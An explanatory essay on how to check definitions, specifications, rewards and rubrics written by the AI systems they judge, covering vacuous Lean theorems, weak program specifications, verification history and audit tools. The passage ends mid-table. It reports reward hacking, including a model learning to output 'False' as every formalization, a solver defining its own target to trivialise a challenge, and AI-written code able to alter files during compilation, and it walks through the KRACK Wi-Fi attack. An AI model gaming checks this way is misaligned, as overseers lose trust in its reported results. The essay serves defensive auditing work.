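# Checking definitions, specifications, rewards and rubrics written by the AI systems they are used to judge

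## What a passed check shows and what it leaves to the definitions

Automatic checkers determine whether a piece of work meets a standard. A proof checker determines whether an argument proves a theorem, a program verifier determines whether code does what someone specified, and a reward function scores an AI system's behaviour during training. Each takes both the work and a definition, which is the text or code that states what the work must satisfy.

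Writing definitions by hand is slow. Formal specifications for 50 entry-level programs took two computer scientists about 220 hours, according to *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025). AI systems now do much of this writing. Often one system writes both the definition and the work that has to meet it, so a pass can mean very little.

### What a proof assistant checks

In mathematics the checker is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that in practice a computer has to check them. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.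 Its main library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and human experts review additions.

Only a small part of Lean checks proofs. Users build proofs with tactics, which are commands that search for steps and fill them in. Tactics can have bugs, but The Lean Language Reference says these do not threaten the soundness of the whole system, because each tactic must produce a finished proof object that is checked by the kernel, a minimal program that does only this. The check does not depend on who or what found the proof, so a proof that nobody has read can still deserve belief. This matters now that some proofs are too long for people to read. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days to generate and runs to 13 million lines.

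Lean's kernel checks a proof against a formal statement. Somebody has to write this statement, which expresses the theorem's claim in Lean's language. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean can show that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement anyone intended. It also cannot show that the definitions used in the statement are the intended ones. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives the example of a library whose "integer multiplication" is some other operation. A theorem about that operation would not be a theorem about multiplication, even if the proof were valid.

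### A false statement and an empty one

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard offers this attempt at it in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read claims of computer-checked proof:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. It looks right, and it compiles. It is also false. Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. (Ruling out that one case would not be enough, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is another. The statement needs the condition that a and b are both positive.)

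Compiling shows only that the statement is well formed. But no proof of it will compile unless the kernel has a bug. Someone who asks an AI system for a proof will get either nothing or a disproof, and reading the disproof will reveal the zeros.

A lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, has an example that goes wrong the other way. The informal claim is that every prime greater than 2 is odd, and a faithful version would be

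```
∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → 2 < p → Odd p
```

Lean also accepts this theorem, under the name `primes_are_odd`:

```
(p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p
```

The statement is that if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd. The proof puts 4 in place of p, which turns the first hypothesis into "4 is prime". That is false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood, so the kernel correctly accepts the proof. The same proof would establish that p is even, or that p is 17. Such a statement is vacuous, meaning it holds for a trivial reason, here because no number is both prime and equal to 4.

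Nobody can prove the false Fermat statement, so failed attempts to prove it can reveal the mistake. The prime statement has a proof, so the checker's report gives no reason to look for a mistake.

Contradictions can be much harder to see than the one created by the condition p = 4. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formalization of an entry on the zeros of the Fresnel integrals in the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work. The formalization's translation back into plain language passed as faithful. Only a review of the proof revealed that two hypotheses, on the completeness of the list of zeros and on their order, could not both hold.

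A theorem can also be vacuous because it assumes a false statement. Suppose a longer theorem says that if Buzzard's version of Fermat holds, then so does X. That version is false, so the theorem is true whatever X is, and its proof needs only the three zeros as a counterexample to the assumption.

Proving a statement is therefore some evidence that the statement is right, but it is better evidence against some mistakes than others. In 2026 the company Axiom Math produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. The statement depends on thousands of lines of AI-written definitions, and in the Xena post Buzzard calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. The proof is good evidence against a missing entry in the list, because the theorem would then be false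 and have no proof. It is hardly any evidence against a list that includes too much or a definition of "finite simple group" that covers too little, since either mistake makes the theorem easier to prove.

### The same parts in software, training and grading

In software, the specification, a precise description of what a program must do, corresponds to the formal statement. The program, together with any hints the verifier needs, corresponds to the proof. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification has preconditions, which restrict the inputs, and postconditions, which the outputs must meet. One of the paper's examples is Max, a program that returns the largest number in a list. Its postcondition requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. Max meets this postcondition, but so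 does a program that returns 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, because the result doesn't have to be in the list. Every program meets the even weaker postcondition `ensures true`.

Tests are partial specifications, and they can be just as empty. *AuXSpec* (2026) gives the example of `#guard true`, a test that passes without running the code under test.

A reward function gives behaviour a numerical score, and reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to do whatever scored high. In the variant that Huang and colleagues use for *SpecRL*, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it. Training treats two answers with the same score alike, even if one is right and the other is wrong. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model must replace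 each of six digits with a pair of digits from a rule table, and the verifier checks only the last pair. Every digit is a 1 or a 2, so 1,024 different twelve-digit answers earn full reward, and only one of them is correct.

When no program can judge the work, as with an essay or medical advice, graders often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often with weights. A person or a judge model (a language model that grades) decides which criteria the answer meets. If a rubric for medical advice puts most of its weight on telling the patient to see a doctor, bad advice that includes this instruction will score well.

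| Setting | Definition D | Work x | Checker V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Formal statement, with every definition it uses | Proof | Kernel |
| Software | Specification or tests | Implementation | Verifier or test run |
| Training | Reward function | Behaviour | Program that computes the reward |
| Grading | Rubric | Answer | Person or judge model |

### When the solver chooses the definition

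Let V(D, x) be 1 if the checker accepts the work x under the definition D, and 0 otherwise. If someone fixes D in advance and the solver chooses only x, a pass shows that x meets D. If D also means what people wanted, then they have what they wanted.

If the solver also chooses D, it succeeds with any pair (D, x) for which V(D, x) = 1, and the easiest way to find such a pair is to pick a D that every x satisfies. With `ensures true` as D, V(D, x) = 1 for every program x, so a pass carries no information about x. In mathematics, the proof still has to be valid, so not every x passes, but a statement with contradictory hypotheses has much the same effect because one short proof works for any conclusion.

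Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) observed a shortcut of this sort in *FormaRL*. They trained language models to translate ordinary mathematical statements into a formal language, a task called autoformalization. A statement was rewarded only if Lean could compile it and a judge model found that it matched the original problem. They then tested what happened when either condition was removed. With compiling as the only condition, the model learned to produce the same simple statement for every problem. Asked to formalize a theorem of complex analysis (if a holomorphic function has a constant imaginary part, the function is constant), it wrote a theorem with a plausible name whose entire content was `False`. All of its outputs compiled, but none matched the source. With matching as the only condition, the model copied the problem's English into its answer. The judge model approved 75% of those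 answers, but Lean could compile only 0.27%.

Which bad definition earns the reward depends on what the rest of the check lets through. `False` worked here, even though nobody can prove it, because the reward did not depend on a proof. If it had, `False` would have earned nothing, and the obvious shortcuts would have been `True` or a pair of contradictory hypotheses.

### Three faults and two causes

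A definition is *wrong* when it describes something other than what people meant, as Buzzard's Fermat statement does, so that good work can fail it. A definition is *weak* when it rules some things out but still accepts work it should reject, as the postcondition for Max does. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found a weak theorem: the original problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version contains only the inequality. A definition is *vacuous* when work satisfies it for a trivial reason, as with `ensures true` or the theorem about a prime equal to 4.

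Researchers often discuss these faults with the words "sound" and "complete", but they disagree on which is which. *AuXSpec* calls a specification sound if every answer it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct answer. In *SpecRL*, Huang and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts everything the given program does, and complete if it accepts nothing else. *AuXSpec* therefore compares the specification with the correct answers, while *SpecRL* compares it with the program's actual behavior, including any bugs.

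Many bad definitions are honest errors. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, give the example of Euler's formula that a polyhedron's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. Euler's notion of a polyhedron did not exclude a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the total is 0, and mathematicians took another hundred years to reach a rigorous definition. Formal languages can introduce other errors. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out that Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses it for "the least n such that…" can therefore fail to require that such an n exists.

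The other cause is selection, meaning training or search that keeps whatever passes. In training, this is usually called reward hacking, which *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes as exploiting weaknesses in the reward specification instead of solving the intended task. It can happen without any intention to deceive, and even when the solver did not write the definition. In one task in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the existing postcondition required only that the result be nonnegative. A program that returned a constant could collect the full reward, and training led to the exploitation of this weakness. Lean's manual, *The Lean Language Reference*, allows for this by putting unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones.

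Selection also changes which errors survive. Suppose an AI system drafts 100 formal statements of hard problems, of which 90 are faithful, 8 are false and 2 are vacuous. It then manages to prove 9 of the faithful statements, none of the false ones and both of the vacuous ones. Vacuous statements were 2% of the drafts and are now 2 of the 11 passes, or 18%. The harder the problems, the worse this gets, because real proofs become rarer and empty ones stay easy. (The numbers are invented, but the direction does not depend on them.)

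### Bugs in the checker are a different problem

V itself can be broken. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns sequences of whole numbers. Lean had accepted the disproof because of a bug in its kernel, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, and the developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. DeMillo and Lipton blame blind spots that the two programs shared, but de Moura traced the failure to two unrelated bugs. By October Lean came with four additional kernels, one of which had a machine-checked proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

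DeMillo and Lipton ask "who checks the definitions?" and "who checks the checker?" as separate questions, and consider both fatal to machine-checked mathematics. That seems too pessimistic about the checker, because a bad proof has to get past every kernel that somebody runs, and each new kernel makes that harder. But extra kernels don't help check the definitions. All five kernels would accept the theorem about the prime that equals 4, even when working correctly.

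People therefore have to read the definitions, though there is less to read than the size of the proofs suggests. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), a report on software verification, notes that theorem statements and the definitions they mention are far more concise than the proof scripts. The statements and definitions can still run to thousands of lines, and much of that may be in imported files rather than alongside the main theorem. Anyone judging such a result first finds the definitions it depends on, then compares them with what people meant. A definition can read well and still accept too much, as in the Fresnel case, so the next step, before a person approves it, is to test it on things it should accept and things it should reject.

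## How wrong specifications passed verification before AI wrote them

People proved things from faulty definitions long before AI systems did, and their record is a baseline for judging AI-written definitions. The oldest well-documented case comes from geometry.

### Euler's polyhedra

Euler's formula holds for a cube, which has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, because 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The picture frame for which it fails has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces if its joints are mitred, so its total is 0. DeMillo and Lipton add a cube with an empty space inside it. If the space is a smaller cube, every count doubles and the total is 4.

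Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) describes how mathematicians responded to solids that broke Euler's formula for polyhedra. Either the formula was false or the solids were not polyhedra. One response was "monster-barring", or narrowing the definition of a polyhedron until it excluded the awkward solid. This kept the formula true by changing the definition to suit it. It would have been cheating if the prover had done it quietly, but it happened in public, where other mathematicians could object that the new definition left out something they cared about.

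De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) say in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians repeatedly reformulated Euler's formula for almost two hundred years. Checking Euler's reasoning more carefully would not have settled the argument, because the problems came from solids he had not considered.

### The 1979 argument over program verification

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis cited this history to attack program verification, then a young field. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, retell it in their own words and use the result. The verification of even a small program can run to dozens of pages that nobody will ever read, so no such social process can begin. They concluded that a verification should not make anyone more confident in the program.

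That argument is about proofs, and much of it no longer applies now that small trusted kernels can check them. The paper also has two shorter arguments about specifications, which hold up better today.

De Millo and colleagues saw two problems with proving that a program meets its specification. First, people's requirements are informal while the program is formal, and the step from one to the other is itself informal. Second, the proof is worth something "only if the specifications and the program are independently derived". In practice, programmers consult the specification to repair a failing program, and they repair the specification after seeing what the program did. De Millo and colleagues did not object to this, but they thought the proof then showed much less, because the program and specification were no longer separate accounts of what people wanted.

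They also doubted that anyone could write a real specification in full. The French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specification of an operating system filled volumes that nobody believed were complete.

The journal printed replies that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, accepted that part of the job is informal, because a proof can show that a program meets its specification (program correctness) but not that the specification is what the users wanted (specification correctness). A verified program might still send out a check for $0.00 because its specification didn't rule that out. Joshua Turner, who worked at an insurance company, went further and argued that a machine-readable specification is itself a kind of program, about as long as the original and just as prone to error, so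 a verifier only compares one encoding with another.

Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical software, wrote that specification errors were the expensive ones. Tests and proofs cannot find them, because the program meets its specification. Users find them "very quickly", and the repair often means rewriting much of the system. Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing organizations, which spent 48% of their staff hours on maintenance and enhancement. Of that time, 17% went to emergency fixes and routine debugging and 40% to enhancements for users. The survey supports Hill's point only loosely, since a user who asks for a new feature has not necessarily found a fault in the old specification.

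Leslie Lamport defended verification outright, arguing that a program with no demonstration of its correctness is only a conjecture. In a later comment, *Letter to the Editor*, he complained that the 1979 paper had contrasted sensible engineers who ignore verification with the most naive people who support it.

De Millo and colleagues replied that nobody had objective evidence that verification worked as well as ordinary testing. They had also predicted that no verifier would ever report success on a complex, real-life program, but this turned out to be wrong. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) survey more than 30 verified systems in use, including compilers and software for a nuclear power station. But they warn that a specification may be wrong or incomplete, and decline to call any of the systems "bug-free".

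### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers and that each came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code and specifications, and tested the running systems with lost packets, duplicated packets and disk errors. They also checked whether a bug in one system had a counterpart in the others.

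They found 16 bugs. They also built a testing toolkit, PK, which can detect 13 of them automatically.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Detected by PK |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 2 |
| Layer joining verified code to the network and disk | 11 | 10 |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

The zero is good evidence for verification, because the researchers spent more than eight months on a search that specifically included protocol bugs. In four unverified systems, a year of bug reports yielded 555 bugs, 12 of them in protocols. (The unverified systems were much larger and had many more users, so Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals.)

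Only two of the 16 bugs were in specifications, but the 11 in the joining layer were also failures to match a description to reality. For example, Chapar's verified code did what had been proved, but the proof assumed a reliable network. The servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets, and a duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one. Such assumptions belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a passed check to mean what people take it to mean.

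A cruder bug was in IronFleet's build tool, which read only the verifier's first message and missed a second one reporting that the prover had crashed. The tool then reported success for any program, including programs that asserted `false`.

The specification bug in IronFleet, which Fonseca and colleagues labelled I1, is a weak specification like Max's. Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, the reply gets lost, and the client sends the request again. A server that treats the second copy as a new request adds 2 instead of 1, so servers normally recognize and ignore duplicates. IronFleet's server did this, but the specification did not require it. To demonstrate the gap, the researchers changed seven lines of the implementation to switch off duplicate handling, and the altered server still passed verification.

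IronFleet's developers confirmed the behaviour but did not accept that it was a bug. They said they had known of the omission, and that their notion of linearizability (roughly, that the copies together act like a single server) did not include carrying out each request exactly once. An application built on top could remove the duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code to say so. Whichever definition is right, a programmer who thought "linearizability" included carrying out each request exactly once would have relied on a guarantee that IronFleet did not provide.

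Bug C4, in Chapar, made a check vacuous. One client uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". A second client that sees the post should also be able to see the photo, and a test program was meant to confirm this. In simplified form it read:

```
read post
if post = "Uploaded":
    read photo
    if post = "": report a violation
```

The last line should test `photo` instead of `post`. By then the program has established that `post` is "Uploaded", so `post` cannot be empty and the test can never report a violation. Changing that one variable name fixed the error.

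PK caught I1 but missed C4. It found I1 by negative testing, which means breaking the implementation on purpose to check whether verification then fails. The tool disabled random pieces of code in functions a developer had chosen, and reran the verifier after each change. It tried three functions, and finding changes that switched off the duplicate handling and still verified took an average of 18 attempts in one, 377 in another and 8,015 in the third. Fonseca and colleagues also confirmed the gap by combining IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proving that a single operation could leave the counter at any value, which no user of a counter would accept. The proof required no changes to the server.

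Neither specification bug made a server misbehave, so ordinary testing would not have revealed either one. The sample is small and all three systems were prototypes, so 2 in 16 should not be treated as the rate for other projects. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, lists similar faults elsewhere. For example, the specification for one disk-writing operation in the verified file system FSCQ did not match what some users expected.

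### A Wi-Fi handshake whose proofs were correct

The most widely used of these faulty specifications protected Wi-Fi. When a laptop joins a network secured with WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This four-way handshake confirms that both sides know a shared secret and gives them a fresh key for encrypting data.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gives a formal proof that covers the handshake. According to *Proving IEEE 802.11i Secure* (Sundararajan, 2008), the proof established that only authorized devices can join, that devices do not join rogue networks, that the device at the other end is live, and that the keys are fresh and secret. These were the properties that the Wi-Fi standard itself listed. *A Modular Security Analysis of EAP and IEEE 802.11* (Brzuska and Jacobsen, version dated March 2017) gives another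 analysis by a different method.

That October, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens made public an attack on the handshake. Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, explains how it works. The encryption combines each packet with a keystream, a string of bits computed from the key and a packet number. No packet number may occur twice with the same key. The attacker, who has to be within radio range, makes it happen as follows:

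1. The access point sends message 3. The laptop replies with message 4, installs the key and starts to send encrypted data, counting its packets from the beginning.
2. The attacker blocks message 4.
3. The access point assumes that message 3 got lost and sends it again.
4. The laptop installs the same key a second time, which sets the packet counter back to its starting value.

The sender now encrypts two different packets, p₁ and p₂, with the same keystream k. The attacker sees p₁ ⊕ k and p₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Any string XORed with itself gives zeros, so XORing the two intercepted packets cancels k and leaves p₁ ⊕ p₂. If the attacker knows or can guess p₁, they can compute p₂.

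The properties that He and colleagues had proved still hold, because the attacker never learns the key and cannot forge handshake messages. According to Vanhoef, their model left out when the laptop installs the key. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that other researchers had proved the encryption secure on the condition that packet numbers never repeat. Those proofs also required a secret key, which the handshake proofs supplied, but nobody had proved that packet numbers would not repeat once the handshake and the encryption ran together.

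The standard had much the same omission. Its original text gave pseudocode for processing the handshake messages but did not say when to process them. Green also blames the standards body, the IEEE, for making its documents hard for outside researchers to get, which meant fewer people might have noticed the omission.

Following the standard exposed a device to the attack. Windows and iOS 10 violated the standard by refusing to accept message 3 a second time, so this version of the attack didn't work on them, though a related attack on the key for group messages did. A conformance test would have passed the vulnerable devices and failed these two.

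*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* tested whether the security definition was at fault or the proofs had covered too little of the system. The researchers built models of the handshake that were open to the attack and used Tamarin, an automated prover, to check them against every security property that the standard requires of the handshake. The vulnerable models violated none of these properties. The standard's definition of a secure handshake was therefore too weak, and even a flawless proof that the handshake met it would not have ruled out the attack. The researchers proposed an additional property, which the vulnerable models do violate.

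Another repair is to enlarge the model. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* describes the first model detailed enough to detect the attacks, because it includes the encryption and the handshakes together. It also gives the first argument, in any formalism, that the patched protocol meets its security guarantees. Such an argument was needed because in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that bypassed their own first countermeasures.

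### When definitions arrive faster than people can use them

In each of these cases, somebody made the mistake while turning an intention, or an assumption about the world, into formal terms. This pattern partly reflects where people looked, since Fonseca and colleagues did not study operating systems or the cores of the verifiers. But they did search hard in the verified protocols and found no mistakes there.

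Hill's remark that users find specification errors very quickly fits only some of the cases. An employee who is paid the wrong amount will complain within the month. But the four-way handshake ran on every protected Wi-Fi network for 14 years without its users noticing a problem, because a weak security definition lets attacks through without stopping anything useful from working. Vanhoef found the flaw when he was rereading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code for another paper and wondered what would happen if one function ran twice. Users notice a definition that is too strict much faster than one that is too permissive. To find the permissive kind, somebody has to ask what the definition would allow, as an attacker does, or build something that depends on it.

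AI systems can now write definitions much faster than people can read them or test them through use. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, and DeMillo and Lipton complain that mathematicians must spend days on the definitions before they can audit the proofs. At two days per manuscript, one person would need 1,444 working days, or about six years, to read the definitions alone. Using a definition also tests it better than reading it does. Each time someone proves a new theorem with a definition from a shared library such as Mathlib, the definition gets some testing, because a wrong one tends to make some expected result unprovable. A definition that an AI system wrote for a single theorem may never be used again.

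The other change concerns independence, which De Millo and colleagues thought essential in 1979. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component fails only if the implementation has a bug and the specification (or the verifier) has a matching bug that hides it. Suppose, with made-up rates, that the implementation is wrong in one case out of 10 and the specification would miss the error in one case out of 10. A bad component then passes in one case out of 100 if the two mistakes are independent, but can pass in as many as one out of 10 if both come from the same misunderstanding. An AI system that writes both the implementation and the specification from a single reading of the request is closer to the second situation.

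IronFleet's specification did not require duplicate handling, but the system's developers knew what such servers are for and wrote the code anyway. The gap did no harm because their knowledge was independent of the specification. An AI system trained only to pass the verifier would have no reason to write that code.

Some of the checking that users do can be done in advance. The proof about the counter required no users and no incident. The researchers took an application that people would plausibly want, assumed only what IronFleet's specification guaranteed, and showed that this was not enough for the application. Anyone who knows which definitions a result depends on can try the same thing as soon as those definitions are written.

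## Finding the definitions behind a machine-checked theorem

A Lean project can contain thousands of definitions, but only some of them affect what its main theorem means. Finding those is mostly mechanical. Jason Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, proposed a procedure after an AI system called Gauss had produced a large proof of the strong prime number theorem, a century-old result on how the primes are distributed. With small additions, it goes like this:

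1. Find the headline statement, the theorem in the code that is supposed to express the result.
2. List every definition the statement uses, every definition those use, and so on down.
3. Cross off the ones that come from a reviewed library such as Mathlib.
4. Copy the statement and the remaining definitions into a separate file, without the proofs, and read it.
5. Run tools that check the whole project and confirm that it proves exactly the statement in that file.

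There was little to read in the Gauss project because the statement used only one definition from outside Mathlib. But Step 3 involves some judgement. Rute asks whether anyone should trust Mathlib's definitions blindly, and suggests tracing them back to common ones that many theorems already use.

A recent algebra result is a good size for trying this out. A group algebra consists of finite sums of group elements with coefficients. Irving Kaplansky conjectured that if ab = 1 in such an algebra, then ba = 1. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a Lean theorem that gives counterexamples with coefficients modulo any prime p. In each, the group is finitely presented, torsion-free and word-hyperbolic, and has a finite two-dimensional classifying space.

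Mathlib defines "finitely presented" and "group algebra", so a reader only needs to check the definitions of torsion-free, word-hyperbolic, and the term about classifying spaces. The paper explains the last two in words. For example, it says that a group is word-hyperbolic if the triangles in a certain graph of the group are uniformly thin, which a group theorist can compare with a textbook. Apart from one technical restriction, the paper's Lean definitions of all three terms are copied from files that OpenAI had published, so checking them once covers both projects, but a mistake in them would also affect both.

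### Definitions that need no reading

Suppose a proof about primes introduces a function called `countDivisors` that counts something other than divisors. The kernel checks the proof using only the function's definition, so the name makes no difference to the check. The proof would still work if you replaced each occurrence of `countDivisors` with its definition. The misleading name also doesn't affect what the final theorem means, because the theorem never mentions the function.

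*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) uses the term *statement closure* for the part that does need reading, which is the statement written out in full, plus the definitions, notations and automatic conversions it relies on, down to a trusted library. The paper gives the example of a helper lemma that uses log(x/x) = 0. This holds even when x is 0, because Lean sets 0/0 and log 0 to 0, though it looks careless. However odd the lemma is, it can't make a faithful main theorem false once the kernel has accepted the complete proof.

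Unfinished proofs are an exception. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof and gives only a warning. If a helper lemma's proof is `sorry`, the main theorem's proof assumes the lemma without establishing it, so someone has to read the lemma's statement and the definitions it uses too.

Notation belongs in the statement closure because it can make a printed statement misleading. Rute gives an example in *A better Lean checker* (2025). One line of code makes the symbol + mean multiplication for natural numbers. Lean then accepts the theorem 1 + 0 = 0, because 1 × 0 = 0. The project builds, the usual checks pass, and Lean's commands for displaying a theorem print `1 + 0 = 0`. This result is absurd enough to notice, but the same trick in a plausible theorem about an unfamiliar subject could mislead a reader who looked only at the printed statement.

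### Axioms and hypotheses

A Lean file can also declare an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An author could declare the theorem itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem ultimately relies on. For the main results in *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a physics paper with Lean code generated partly by Anthropic's Claude, it reports only Lean's three standard ones:

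- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: objects that count as equivalent become equal when Lean forms a quotient.
- `Classical.choice`: Lean may pick an element from any collection that is known to be nonempty.

Most mathematicians accept all three. Anything else on the list needs an explanation. An unfinished proof appears as `sorryAx`. Another common entry comes from `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code, so trusting the proof also means trusting the compiler.

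A theorem with a clean axiom list can still rest on other assumptions. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper, comes with about 240,000 lines of Lean code that use only the three standard axioms. Yet its main theorems depend on 16 or 17 "literature inputs", published results that the project takes as given. Since these are not axioms, they must enter as hypotheses, so the code proves only that the theorems hold if the inputs do. The paper states this, but the axiom list doesn't show it. The Lean statement of each input also needs checking, because if even one claimed more than the published result and was false, any theorem that assumed it would be vacuous.

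### Comparing the project with a trusted file

Step 5 guards against a project that proves something slightly different from what the reader approved. *Comparator*, a tool from the Lean Focused Research Organization, works with two files. The Challenge file contains the theorem, any definitions it needs, and `sorry` in place of the proof. The Solution file comes from whoever claims to have a proof. Comparator builds both in a sandbox, which limits what code in the Solution can do to the rest of the computer. It then checks three things:

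- Everything used in the Challenge's statement is the same in the Solution.
- The proof uses only the axioms that the user has permitted.
- Lean's kernel accepts the proof.

The user can also run a second kernel, as *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) did. Rute's fake theorem would fail the first check, because + would mean addition in the Challenge and multiplication in the Solution. Compiling the Solution before running Comparator is unsafe, because AI-written Lean code can change other files, including the Challenge, as it compiles.

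*SafeVerify* takes much the same approach with a target file and a submission. It requires each definition in the target to reappear unchanged, unless the target left it unfinished for the solver to complete. This exemption can reach further than intended, because the solver may also change a finished definition that uses an unfinished one. SafeVerify also rechecks only the submitted file, not the files it imports, so Rute suggests running SafeVerify together with lean4checker, which can recheck every file in a project.

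When a challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in, the solver can again choose its own standard. In an example from Comparator's documentation, a challenge asks for a proof of `RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution`, and the solver has to define `ChallengeSolution`. The intended answers are `True` and `False`, but the solver can define it as `RiemannHypothesis`, so that the proof only has to show that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation requires another check, possibly by a person, whenever a solver supplies a definition.

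Both tools depend on the trusted file, and everything it imports, meaning what people intended. For some results this is easy to confirm. *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* tells readers to audit a single file, which imports only Mathlib. The file defines the number of pairs of points exactly distance 1 apart and uses it to state a theorem that disproves one form of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In *Lean Eval*, a benchmark built on Comparator, the benchmark's authors write all the trusted statements, so a solver cannot weaken them. If an AI system writes both the Challenge and the Solution, a pass shows only that the system proved its own statement.

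### Scoring the proof and the statement separately

Mickus and Petkevičius designed ProofVMM so that a finished proof cannot make up for a wrong statement. They grade each theorem on a scale of five levels:

| Level | What exists |
|---|---|
| 0 | A claim and perhaps a proof in ordinary language |
| 1 | A Lean statement that compiles, with its proof missing or resting on added axioms |
| 2 | A proof that is complete in itself but depends on unfinished lemmas, or uses a shortcut such as `native_decide` |
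| 3 | A complete proof, including every lemma, that uses only the standard axioms and that others can rebuild |
| 4 | A version that meets Mathlib's standards and has passed review by its maintainers |

A theorem gets two scores on this scale, a technical level and a credited level. The technical level depends on the proof alone. The credited level can't exceed the technical level or a cap set by an audit of the statement closure. The cap is 4 for a faithful statement, 2 for a special case of the claim, and 0 for a statement that is weaker than the claim or about something else. Unfinished lemmas have their own caps.

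The inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 holds for all a and b that are at least 0. Suppose an AI system writes a Lean version that requires a and b to be at least 1, and then proves it completely. The technical level is 3, but the credited level is 0 because the theorem doesn't cover numbers such as ½. Mickus and Petkevičius put the main audit of the statement between levels 1 and 2, so a project can catch this mistake before completing the proof. The audit compares the Lean statement with a "claim card", filled in beforehand, that records the variables, hypotheses and conclusion of the original claim.

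They tried the scheme on a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying whole numbers, which ran on Prove2Me, a platform for collaborative formalization. The campaign had 10 parts, called missions, with 289 separate entries after removing duplicates. The platform marked 87.9% of the entries as proved. Five missions had complete proofs, but only three of those established their claims in full. The other two covered fixed numerical cases of more general claims. In a separate session, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, none of which brought the target any closer to a proof. The share of entries marked "proved" was therefore a poor guide to how much of the campaign's goal had been reached. (Mickus and Petkevičius relied on the platform's record that the proofs pass, and had not yet rerun them.)

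The credited level, scored from 0 to 4, is less objective than it looks. Requiring a and b to be at least 1 and proving a bound only in dimension 2 both restrict the claim to some of its cases, but the first scores 0 and the second can score 2. The difference depends largely on whether the author declares the restriction. Rewarding disclosure is sensible, but a score of 2 therefore doesn't measure how much of the claim is missing.

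### How much is left to read

The amount of reading has little to do with the length of the proof. The figures below come mainly from Buzzard's Xena post:

| Result | Code that a reader has to check | Surrounding code |
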